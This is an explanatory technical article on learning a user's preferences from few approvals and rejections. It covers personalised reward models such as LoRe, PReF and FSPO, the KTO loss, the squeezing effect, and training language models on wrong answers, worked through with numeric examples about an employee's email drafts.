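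A constant PU correction wouldn't have prevented this, because it doesn't change the order of the replies. ImplicitRM might not have either, since it would have had to infer from the hearts alone whether a popular goodbye was satisfying or merely easy to mark. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which adds a second source of judgement.

For a single employee, the simplest remedy may be to keep a better record of what she has read. If the program shows her ten randomly chosen drafts and asks whether she likes each one, each answer is a confirmed like or dislike, and the propensity no longer matters. The answers also give a very rough estimate of π. It is very rough because someone who likes 20 per cent of drafts has about an 11 per cent chance of liking none of the ten.

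## Filling in one person's preferences from what is known of others

A program can learn little about one employee's taste from ten confirmed verdicts alone. But a service with thousands of users has records of which preferences tend to go together. If most people who like curt replies dislike emojis, an employee's approval of one curt reply is evidence that they dislike emojis, even if they have never judged a reply that contained one.

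### Three types of user

Suppose the records show three types of user, who differ in how often they like a curt reply. A new user labels one curt reply as liked or disliked. To find the probability that this user belongs to each type, Bayes' rule multiplies the type's share of users by the probability that the type would give that label, then rescales the three results to add up to 1.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
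| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of users | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of liking a curt reply | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share × probability of a like | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Estimate after one like | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Share × probability of a dislike | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Estimate after one dislike | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The dislike moves the estimate more, lowering the probability of type 1 by 0.368, while a like raises it by 0.226. The like moves it less because it was the more likely verdict, with a probability of 0.62. The expected change, averaged over the two possible verdicts, must be zero, since otherwise the program should have changed its estimate already. So 0.62 × 0.226 equals 0.38 × 0.368, and the less likely verdict always moves the estimate more, whether it is a like or a dislike. If the three types liked a rambling reply with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a like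 would be the less likely verdict and would move the estimate more.

A program that writes drafts to please its user should mostly get approvals, so rejections will usually be more informative. This doesn't depend on the shape of the two classes or, unlike the size principle, on likes being random draws from a category.

A user's verdict on a curt reply also changes predictions about their other preferences. Suppose the three types of user like emojis with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Before any verdict, a new user has a 0.40 chance of liking them. Approving one curt reply lowers this to 0.27, and rejecting one raises it to 0.61.

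### Personal weights on shared dimensions

People don't really come in three types, so recent methods let each person combine shared tastes in their own proportions. Three groups published nearly the same model in early 2025: Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, who call their method PReF; and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. In all three, a person's reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

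r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

The functions φ score the answer on d dimensions that everyone shares, and the weights w belong to one person. Training has three steps.

1. The developer collects pairwise comparisons from many people and records who made each one.
2. The developer fits the shared dimensions and everybody's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. For a new person, the developer freezes the dimensions and fits only that person's weights to a few comparisons.

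Step 3 is easy because few weights remain to be learned. Bose and colleagues describe each answer by 4,096 numbers, so a personal reward model built directly on these would need 4,096 weights, while one of the main versions tested by Barreto and colleagues needs 32.

Suppose training has found two dimensions that correspond to brevity and warmth, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, as in LoRe. The employee's weight is w on brevity and 1 − w on warmth. She prefers a draft with brevity 3 and warmth 1 to one with brevity 1 and warmth 2. The preferred draft scores higher by 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1, so the best fit to this one comparison is w = 1, as though she cared only about brevity. She then prefers a draft with brevity 1 and warmth 3 to one with brevity 2 and warmth 0. The difference in score is now 3 − 4w, which is negative at w = 1, so that weight predicts the wrong choice.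 The value of w that makes the two choices most probable together is about 0.51.

Real dimensions rarely have such clear meanings. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a developer can mix the dimensions and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. The comparisons therefore determine the space of possible tastes but not its axes. Recording who made each comparison still matters. When Barreto and colleagues learned the features without distinguishing between people and then fitted personal weights, the resulting model was no better than one without them.

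Bose and colleagues measured how often LoRe correctly predicted which of two answers a new user preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time. The pooled model in the table learns one reward for everyone.

| Test | New users | Comparisons from each | Pooled model | LoRe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 643 real people | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 20 real people | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
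| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 20 real people | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The PRISM result is the most relevant because it comes from real people who each supplied only about four labels. Two older personalised methods did worse than the pooled model on the same new users. One of them, PAL, scored 70.8 per cent on people in its training data but only 59.0 per cent on new ones. LoRe scored 71.0 per cent on both groups. Its accuracy on new users rose with the number of comparisons, so at least part of the gain came from fitting the individual.

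The results in the other rows are less impressive. On Reddit, most of the advantage disappeared when the pooled model had more training data. The simulated users' tastes were weighted sums of scores from ten existing reward models, so LoRe's central assumption was guaranteed to hold.

Barreto and colleagues also simulated their users. They measured 13 features of each answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user liked or disliked each feature. They didn't give their model these features, so it had to learn its own from comparisons. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

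### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

After each answer, PReF estimates how uncertain the person's weights are in every direction and bases the next question on the most uncertain one. Suppose earlier questions have given five units of information about the weight on warmth and one about the weight on brevity. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the information, so the weight on warmth is 0.45 times as uncertain as the weight on brevity. The next question should therefore offer a short answer and a long one that are equally warm. PReF uses a language model to write two answers that differ as much as possible in the chosen direction.

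With simulated users, five such answers were enough for PReF to beat a standard reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested it on 28 volunteers, who made 15 comparisons each. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to the default answers of GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, 67 per cent of the time. The gain is real, but the study was too small to measure it precisely, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57 to 77 per cent.

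### Inferring a new user from examples in the prompt

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to work out a user's taste from the user's comparisons, which are put in the prompt, so it doesn't fit any weights for a new user. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model is trained on many small learning problems, here one per user, so that it can solve a new one from a few examples.

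1. The training procedure picks a user and puts a random sample of their comparisons in the prompt.
2. It adds a new question with two answers, and adjusts the model to favour the answer that this user preferred.
3. It repeats this with other users and other samples.

After training, a new user's comparisons go in the prompt and the model's parameters stay the same. Optionally, the model first writes a description of the user from the comparisons, then answers. Nine comparisons have 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 512 kinds of user.

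Singh and colleagues couldn't find a large enough set of comparisons from real people, so they made one with language models. For their most general test, they generated 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location, and had a model choose between answers on behalf of each persona. If the persona's description didn't determine a choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a matching preference to the description, which kept each simulated user's choices consistent.

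With eight comparisons in the prompt, FSPO's answers beat the original language model's 83 per cent of the time, according to a judge model that had read the persona. With the written description, the figure was 90 per cent, almost the same as for a model that was told the true persona. A model trained on the same kind of comparisons without personalisation won 72 per cent of the time. FSPO won 66 per cent with one comparison, 69 per cent with two and 72 per cent with four, so it needed more than four to do better than the unpersonalised model.

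In the study with real people, 50 participants each made nine comparisons, then judged answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68 per cent of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate answers from the training data 72 per cent of the time. Neither of the other two models had received the unpersonalised comparison training that did so well with simulated users, so some of FSPO's advantage may have come from generally better answers rather than from personalisation.

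In a further, more convincing test on PRISM, FSPO predicted real users' choices with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.7 per cent for a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. LoRe scored lower on PRISM, but the two groups ran their tests separately, so the scores may not be comparable.

Training across users seems to be important for this approach. Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten comparisons from each simulated user in the prompt, without any special training, and neither model did better than chance. However, the simulated users had odd tastes, such as a liking for adverbs, and newer models might do better, since both of these date from 2024.

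### Demonstrations as likes and the model's outputs as dislikes

*Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh et al., 2024) introduced DITTO, an earlier method that doesn't need other users' comparisons. The user supplies fewer than ten demonstrations, such as emails they have written. DITTO first trains a language model briefly to imitate these demonstrations. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO treats every demonstration as preferred to all of those answers. It trains the model on these pairs, has it generate new answers and repeats the process.

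With seven demonstrations and ten outputs for each, DITTO has 70 pairs to train on, but these contain no more information about the user than the seven emails do. The prior knowledge comes from the language model, which can already write a competent email and only has to learn how this person's emails differ. Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on the writing of real authors and in a study with 16 participants. Its win rate was on average 19 percentage points higher than that of the alternatives, which included putting the demonstrations in the prompt and training the model only to imitate them.

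DITTO's negatives are unlabelled examples. If the employee would approve 20 of the program's 100 drafts, a fifth of the negatives are acceptable to her. The robots that Xu and Denil studied had the same problem once they began to succeed. The problem is milder in DITTO because each pair only ranks her own email above the draft, and that ranking may be correct even if she would happily send the draft. Singh and colleagues object that collecting such explicit corrections is expensive and often impractical at scale.

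*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a method that needs no comparisons or other preference labels from the user. A language model writes 64 candidate answers with the user's profile in its prompt, and a small ranking model picks the one closest to what the user would have written. The paper compares this method with LoRe, PReF and others that do need preference labels, measuring how much the wording of the chosen answer overlaps with a reference text. This overlap may be a poor guide to whether users will approve of an answer, since people often want an assistant to write better than they do.

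### Which methods treat the two labels differently

LoRe, PReF and the model of Barreto and colleagues learn from symmetric pairs. In PReF, reversing every choice a person made would only flip the sign of that person's weights. FSPO's main stage is also symmetric, but an earlier stage trains the model to imitate only the preferred answers. DITTO obtains likes and dislikes differently, since the user supplies only the likes, but it then uses both in a symmetric pairwise formula.

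Unlike KTO, which trains language models on verdicts on single answers, none of these methods gives approvals and rejections separate weights. The employee's three approvals and two rejections would become six pairs, each matching an approved draft with a rejected one. Like any comparisons, these pairs don't show which drafts are good enough to send, so a program that sends emails by itself would also have to keep the original verdicts.

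The three-type calculation accepts single verdicts. It applies the same rule to likes and dislikes, and their effects differ only because one is less likely in the population.

### Whether a human sense of similarity helps

The features a system starts with are another form of prior knowledge. If a language model represents two actions as similar when people consider them very different, it will wrongly apply a judgement about one to the other. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether more human-like similarity judgements make values quicker and safer to learn.

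Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained similarity judgements from about 20 language models, and scored each model by how closely its judgements correlated with the human ones. They then built a simple learning program for each model, which used that model's similarity judgements and couldn't change them.

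In each round, the program chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's moral rating. It learned about 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Programs with more human-like similarities chose higher-rated actions, and fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and on the unfamiliar actions.

Mathematically, the prediction seems to depend most on the similarities between old and new items. Suppose a program has seen two drafts, both rated 1, and predicts the rating of a new draft. Let a be the similarity of the new draft to each old one, and b the similarity of the old drafts to each other. The prediction is 2a / (1 + b). If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this gives 0.8. An error that lowers a by 0.3 reduces the prediction by 0.4, while the same error in b raises it by only 0.2. The experiments with language models showed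 the same pattern.

Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness. More human-like similarities helped the programs generalise for nine of the ten. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. Human similarities were also not the best choice in a control test, where the reward was the number of characters in the description. So the benefit seems to depend on whether people share the way of judging that the program has to learn.

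This study supports using good features, but it doesn't test learning from a few labels, because a thousand rounds on 25 actions is an average of 40 ratings per action. For the ten kinds of judgement, the ratings were averages over 20 people, all English speakers from the United States, so the programs learned a group's opinion instead of an individual's. The language models also differed in many other ways that could have affected the results. In a separate simulation, performance fell when the researchers corrupted the similarities. Below a certain level of agreement, the programs did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity. But the uncorrupted similarities came directly from the moral scores, which made the link between the two unusually strong.

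### People unlike the training population

These methods can misread anyone whose tastes are unlike those of the people in the training data. In the three-type example, the users who like curt replies tend to dislike emojis. Suppose a new user always likes both, and the program is given 50 likes of each. No type fits this user well, but type 2 fits best, because its chance of liking both a curt reply and an emoji is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, compared with 0.18 for type 1 and 0.09 for type 3. As the labels accumulate, the probability the program assigns to type 2 rises to 99 per cent. It then gives the next emoji a 40 per cent chance of a like, although the user has liked all 50 so far.

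Methods with continuous weights can represent many combinations that this example can't, but they still can't represent preferences outside the shared dimensions. LoRe also doesn't allow negative weights, so if every shared dimension rewards warmth to some extent, it can't represent a person who prefers cold replies. PReF and the model of Barreto and colleagues could, because they allow negative weights.

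Barreto and colleagues also show why collecting more labels from the same people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose m people supply n comparisons each. For a given model, the gap between its average loss on this data and its average loss over the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(a/n + b))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here a is the average variation in loss within one person's comparisons, and b is the variation between people's average losses. Adding comparisons per person (n) shrinks only a/n, while adding people (m) shrinks the whole bound. With a = 0.04, b = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.047 for 100 people with ten comparisons each, and unlimited comparisons from the same people would reduce it only to 0.042. One comparison from each of 1,000 people uses the same number of labels as the first case but gives 0.020. The bound assumes that the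 training users are a random sample of the population, so it does not apply to people outside that population. It also limits only an average, so errors for a rare group within the population could still be large.

Some experiments come closer to testing unusual users. Singh and colleagues trained FSPO to write film reviews for simulated users with particular tastes, then tested it on new combinations of tastes, such as a preference for concise, negative reviews. Given eight comparisons, it beat the original model 80 per cent of the time on the trained tastes and 74 per cent on the new combinations. Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people and held out one at a time. Given 50 comparisons from the held-out model, their method matched or beat a pooled model in most cases. These results suggest a moderate loss of accuracy on unfamiliar tastes, but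 in the first test FSPO had already seen each component of the new combinations in training.

Most other tests provide very little evidence about unusual people. Bose and colleagues divided the people in each dataset at random, so the new users came from the same population as the training users. They also left out PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 labels. For FSPO, Singh and colleagues regenerated their data when the simulated users disagreed with one another too much, so that the model could learn from overlaps between users. This probably removed some of the hardest cases. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another personalised reward model, makes robustness across users one of its research questions, but it also splits each dataset into known and new users.

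An overall accuracy of 71 per cent could mean 75 per cent for nine-tenths of users and 35 per cent, which is worse than random guessing, for the rest. Developers could check for this by reporting the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users.

A developer can also allow for people who fit none of the known types. In the three-type example, the developer could add a fourth type with a prior probability of 1 per cent, whose chances of liking curt replies and emojis are unknown, with every value equally likely. The probability that such a person likes the first five of each is (1/6)², or about 0.028, compared with 0.0003 for type 2. After those ten likes, the fourth type's probability is 59 per cent, and the predicted chance of liking the next emoji is 63 per cent. After ten likes of each, the fourth type's probability is close to 100 per cent. From then on, the program predicts from that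 user's own verdicts, so it needs many more of them than it would for a typical user.

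## Training language models on approved and rejected answers

A developer can train the language model directly on an employee's approvals and rejections of single drafts, without pairing the drafts or building a reward model first. Training makes the model more likely to write the approved drafts and less likely to write the rejected ones.

The usual method for pairs of answers is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a counterpart for answers judged individually, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

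### The KTO loss

KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. If the current model writes answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and the reference model writes it with probability π_ref(y|x), the answer's score is

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The score starts at 0. A score of 2 means the model has become e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write the answer.

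The reference point, z₀, is the average score of the answers the current model writes. It equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has drifted from its frozen copy. KTO uses only the difference r − z₀, so an approved answer counts as a gain only if the model has raised that answer's probability by more than it has raised the probability of its typical output. Sampling new answers is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging those scores. If the average is negative, they use zero.

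The value of an answer is

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the person approved it, and

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the person rejected it.

The loss is the average of λ − v, where the weight λ is λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. The constant β determines how quickly the value v levels off as an answer moves away from the reference point.

Each update holds z₀ fixed. The loss raises the log-probability of an approved answer, or lowers that of a rejected one, with strength λβs(1 − s), where s = σ(β(r − z₀)). The table gives four cases with both weights at 1, β = 0.1 and z₀ = 1.

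| Draft | r | r − z₀ | Value | Loss | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 2 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.0249 up |
| Rejected | −1 | −2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.0248 down |
| Approved, but now very unlikely | −39 | −40 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.0018 up |
| Rejected, and now very unlikely | −39 | −40 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0018 down |

Suppose the step size turns a push of 0.025 into a change of 0.25 in the log-probability, and assume that changing one draft's log-probability doesn't affect another's. The first draft's score then rises from 2 to 2.25, which makes the model about 28 per cent more likely to write it. The second draft's score falls from −1 to −1.25, which makes the model about 22 per cent less likely to write it.

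The last row shows that KTO almost stops pushing once a rejected answer has become rare. More surprisingly, KTO barely corrects the model in the third row, even though the model is badly wrong about that draft. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because an approval that conflicts so strongly with the rest of the data may be a mistake, but they acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. With the logarithmic curve that DPO uses, the push in the third row would be 0.098, about 56 times as strong. When they tried this curve in KTO, accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

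### Whether the weights express loss aversion

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. One might expect KTO to weight rejections more heavily for the same reason, and Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, reads it that way in support of a general argument that prohibitions are easier to learn than preferences. But both weights are 1 by default. Where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

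λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5.

With 10 approvals and 100 rejections, this means giving each approval 10 to 15 times the weight of a rejection. A factor of 10 corrects for the unequal counts, and the rest favours approvals by up to 50 per cent, which is the opposite of loss aversion. With the default weights, the employee's three approvals and two rejections give a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the weight on her rejections by 2.25 would lower the ratio to 0.67, well below the range.

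The range comes from experiments, not from the theory. On one dataset with equal numbers of each label, halving λ_D reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 30.5 per cent, and doubling it reduced accuracy to 45.3 per cent. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving approvals slightly more weight, because good answers raise scores on most benchmarks more than bad ones lower them, but giving rejections more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language. The weights therefore depend on the developer's purpose and the make-up of the data. KTO's main borrowings from prospect theory are the reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions.

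### How KTO compared with training on pairs

In the 2024 experiments, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO performed as well as DPO or better. In one test, people compared answers from Mistral-7B with the answers already in the dataset. They preferred the model's answers 72.9 per cent of the time after KTO and 62.1 per cent after DPO, in 214 comparisons each. KTO also worked when the numbers of approved and rejected answers were very unequal. With Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after the researchers had discarded 90 per cent of the approved answers and raised λ_D to 13.33. When they kept only approved answers, KTO did about as well as ordinary training to imitate those answers.

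The researchers derived most of the verdicts in these tests from pairs of answers, labelling the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. They call this a naive assumption, since the better of two answers may still be bad. The data also combined judgements from many people. When people disagree about two answers, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. This helps average out one employee's careless clicks, but if two colleagues train a shared model, it will tend to reflect the preferences of whoever gives more verdicts.

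KTO remains in use. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on its separate treatment of the two labels to make reasoning models more factual.

### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. A rejection doesn't determine which ones; that depends on how the model computes probabilities. It gives each option a number called a logit, and the option's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers a rejected option's log-probability reduces its logit by (1 − its probability) and raises every other logit by that option's own probability, so likely alternatives get a larger boost than unlikely ones.

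Suppose a model can write only four replies to a certain email.

| Reply | Before | After one step against the friendly reply | After one step against the jokey reply | Jokey reply deleted, others rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 55.0% | 38.2% | 64.1% | 57.9% |
| Formal | 30.0% | 44.1% | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| Terse | 10.0% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Jokey | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

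When the employee rejects the friendly reply, most of the probability it loses goes to the formal one, even though she has never said that she likes formal replies. This happens because the formal reply was already the model's second most likely, a ranking that comes from pretraining on other people's writing. One rejection is enough to produce a better reply if that ranking is good, but if she finds the friendly reply too stiff, the model has moved in the wrong direction.

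Rejecting the jokey reply also makes the formal and terse replies less likely, although she didn't object to either, and the friendly reply gains more probability than the jokey one loses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets worse as the rejected answer becomes less likely. A real model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same arithmetic applies to each choice. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument to the probabilities of whole answers in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

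So it matters which bad answers a developer uses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, traces squeezing under DPO to easy negatives, which are rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. The paper attributes the problem to the poorly controlled push against the rejected answer rather than to preference training itself. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and describes training a separate model to write plausible but wrong reasoning. By this standard, drafts the employee's own program has just written are good negatives, because the program is still likely to write them.

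### Rejecting answers without damaging the model

Training repeatedly against a rejected answer can do more harm than a single step. The logarithm of the answer's probability has no lower limit, so a loss that simply lowers it can always fall further. All of a network's answers depend on the same parameters, so continuing to lower one answer's probability can eventually damage the others. Raising the probability of an approved answer doesn't have this problem, because a probability can't exceed 1.

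KTO's flattening curve is one safeguard. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with a straight line, so that the push never weakened, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6 to 6.1 per cent. But the straight-line version still scored 42.0 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above the model trained with DPO.

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* uses a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Its starting point is that the probability of an answer being good is 1 minus the probability of its being bad. The ideal new model should therefore be the old one with the bad answers removed, as in the last column of the table. Rewriting the training objective in terms of bad answers gives, for rejections alone, the loss

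(average log-probability of the rejected answers) + β × KL(π_ref, π).

The KL term rises when the model abandons answers that the reference model gave, and it appears only when the method learns from rejections.

In the four-reply example, if only the jokey reply is rejected, the minimum of this loss is exactly the last column when β = 1/0.05 = 20. If β is smaller, the penalty is too weak to offset the push against the jokey reply, and the loss again has no lower limit. If β is larger, the model keeps some jokey replies. The right β depends on how much of the model's output is bad. A developer with two rejections doesn't know that, so β needs tuning.

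### Using the model's own answers as an anchor

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to train a model to be harmless without using approved answers. They had found that the preferred answers in safety datasets are often harmful themselves, so training on them can reinforce what the developer wants to remove. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), compares each rejected answer with several that the model has written itself. Its loss is

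−log σ(β × (average score of the model's own answers) − α × (score of the rejected answer)),

where the scores are log-ratios like KTO's, and α and β are constants. The method is almost the reverse of DITTO, which ranks a user's own emails above everything the model writes. D²O ranks what the model writes above everything a person has rejected. Raising the model's own answers gives the lost probability somewhere suitable to go, and averaging over 11 of them limits the damage if one is bad.

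The main experiment trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts. Two reward models scored the trained model's answers for harm and helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged how often they beat the original model's. The last column doesn't count ties as wins.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
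| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Only pushing rejected answers down | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on rejected answers and the model's own | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O, own answers written without added instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

D²O reduced harm the most, but it also made the model less helpful than before. The improvement depended on more than rejections. Duan and colleagues had added instructions to the prompts, including moral ones, to get better anchors, and without them nearly all the improvement disappeared (last row). People labelled only bad answers, but the model could already write better ones when asked, and the method trained it to do so by default.

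Both scores in the second row are close to the original model's, and so is the result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (38.63 compared with 38.61). They don't support Duan and colleagues' description of this row as catastrophic unlearning, in which a model loses its general abilities. Simply pushing bad answers down seems to have had very little effect in this experiment. The collapse of the straight-line version of KTO is better evidence that unlimited pushing is dangerous.

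A further test, with Phi-3-mini, added good answers selected with the help of GPT-4o. The harmfulness score hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Good examples helped guide the model even though the method was built around rejections.

### Learning mathematics from wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model writes eight answers to each of 7,500 problems, and an automatic checker gives each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1. The researchers split this training into positive sample reinforcement, which updates the model only on its correct answers, and negative sample reinforcement, which updates it only on its wrong ones.

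Penalising a wrong answer moves probability as shown in the four-reply table, but two things limit the effect. The method penalises only mistakes that the model still makes, so rare mistakes are seldom penalised and mistakes that have disappeared cause no further updates. The update is also small for any token that the model is nearly certain of, because it is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. This helps protect ordinary grammar, which appears in wrong answers as well as right ones.

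Zhu and colleagues measured success by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This measure favours models whose answers vary. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50 per cent for every k. A model with a 40 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores 40 per cent for one attempt and 98 per cent for eight. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of competition problems. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that use both approved and rejected answers.

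| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
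| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on wrong answers alone raises the share of problems solved by 12.5 percentage points with one attempt, 1.7 with eight and none with 256. The original model could already solve nearly all of these problems given enough attempts, and the training made it more likely to succeed on the first. Training on correct answers gives a similar gain with one attempt but makes the model worse than the original with eight or more, because the model then concentrates on a few solutions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the score of 53.3 per cent with 256 attempts means 16 solved, only two more than the original model.

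Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but in a second experiment the researchers trained it with this mode turned off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it scored with the mode on. Training on correct answers alone didn't improve the score. The pretrained model already had the skill, and penalising mistakes was enough to make it use that skill.

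None of this shows that a model can learn someone's taste from rejections. In mathematics, a wrong answer is wrong for everyone, and the checker grades 60,000 answers in one pass through the problems, while the employee has rejected only two drafts. More importantly, pretraining on mathematics makes correct solutions fairly likely, so when training makes a mistake less likely, the probability it loses has a good chance of going to a correct solution. Pretraining also makes common styles of email likely, but that helps the employee only if her taste is common. High scores for 256 attempts matter less to her too, because she would have to read the drafts herself, whereas a checker can pick out the one correct answer in mathematics.

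Zhu and colleagues list other limits. They tested mostly Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics, and performance declined noticeably when training on wrong answers continued for hundreds of steps. Performance didn't decline this way with the mixed version, which gave correct answers a tenth of their normal weight.

### Comparing one-sided and mixed training

Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), using a method called DAPO as the mixed version. They found that the earlier result held only in part.

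| Model | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved | Improved | Improved most |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved steadily |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fell sharply, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning | No steady progress, and eventually garbled text | Improved |

Training on wrong answers alone roughly matched mixed training for 32 attempts on the first model, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, but not on the other models. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to penalties that each take some probability from tokens the model considers likely. Over many updates, enough of that probability reaches irrelevant tokens to spoil the output. Both studies found that training on rejected answers alone can eventually fail, and that including some correct answers is safer.

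They also tested the squeezing effect by changing the weight on particular tokens in wrong answers. The model's output became more varied with extra weight on tokens to which it gave a high probability, and less varied with extra weight on unlikely tokens. Both results are what we would expect from the four-reply example. Their method, A3PO, puts extra weight on likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in correct ones, then reduces that extra weight as training proceeds. Across five reasoning tests, models trained with A3PO scored on average 3.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher than those trained with DAPO, depending on the model.

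The best balance between the two kinds of label differs between studies. Tang and colleagues got their best results on new problems when they gave correct answers half the weight of wrong ones, while Zhu and colleagues used a tenth. KTO's recommended range gives approvals the same total weight as rejections or slightly more. KTO learns from a fixed collection of answers, many of which the model might never write, so rejections in KTO are more likely to cause squeezing. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote every answer itself, and too much weight on the correct ones makes it repeat them. Neither set of experiments settles the ratio for an employee's email program. A developer would have to try several ratios and compare the results on verdicts held back from training, which requires far more than five marks.

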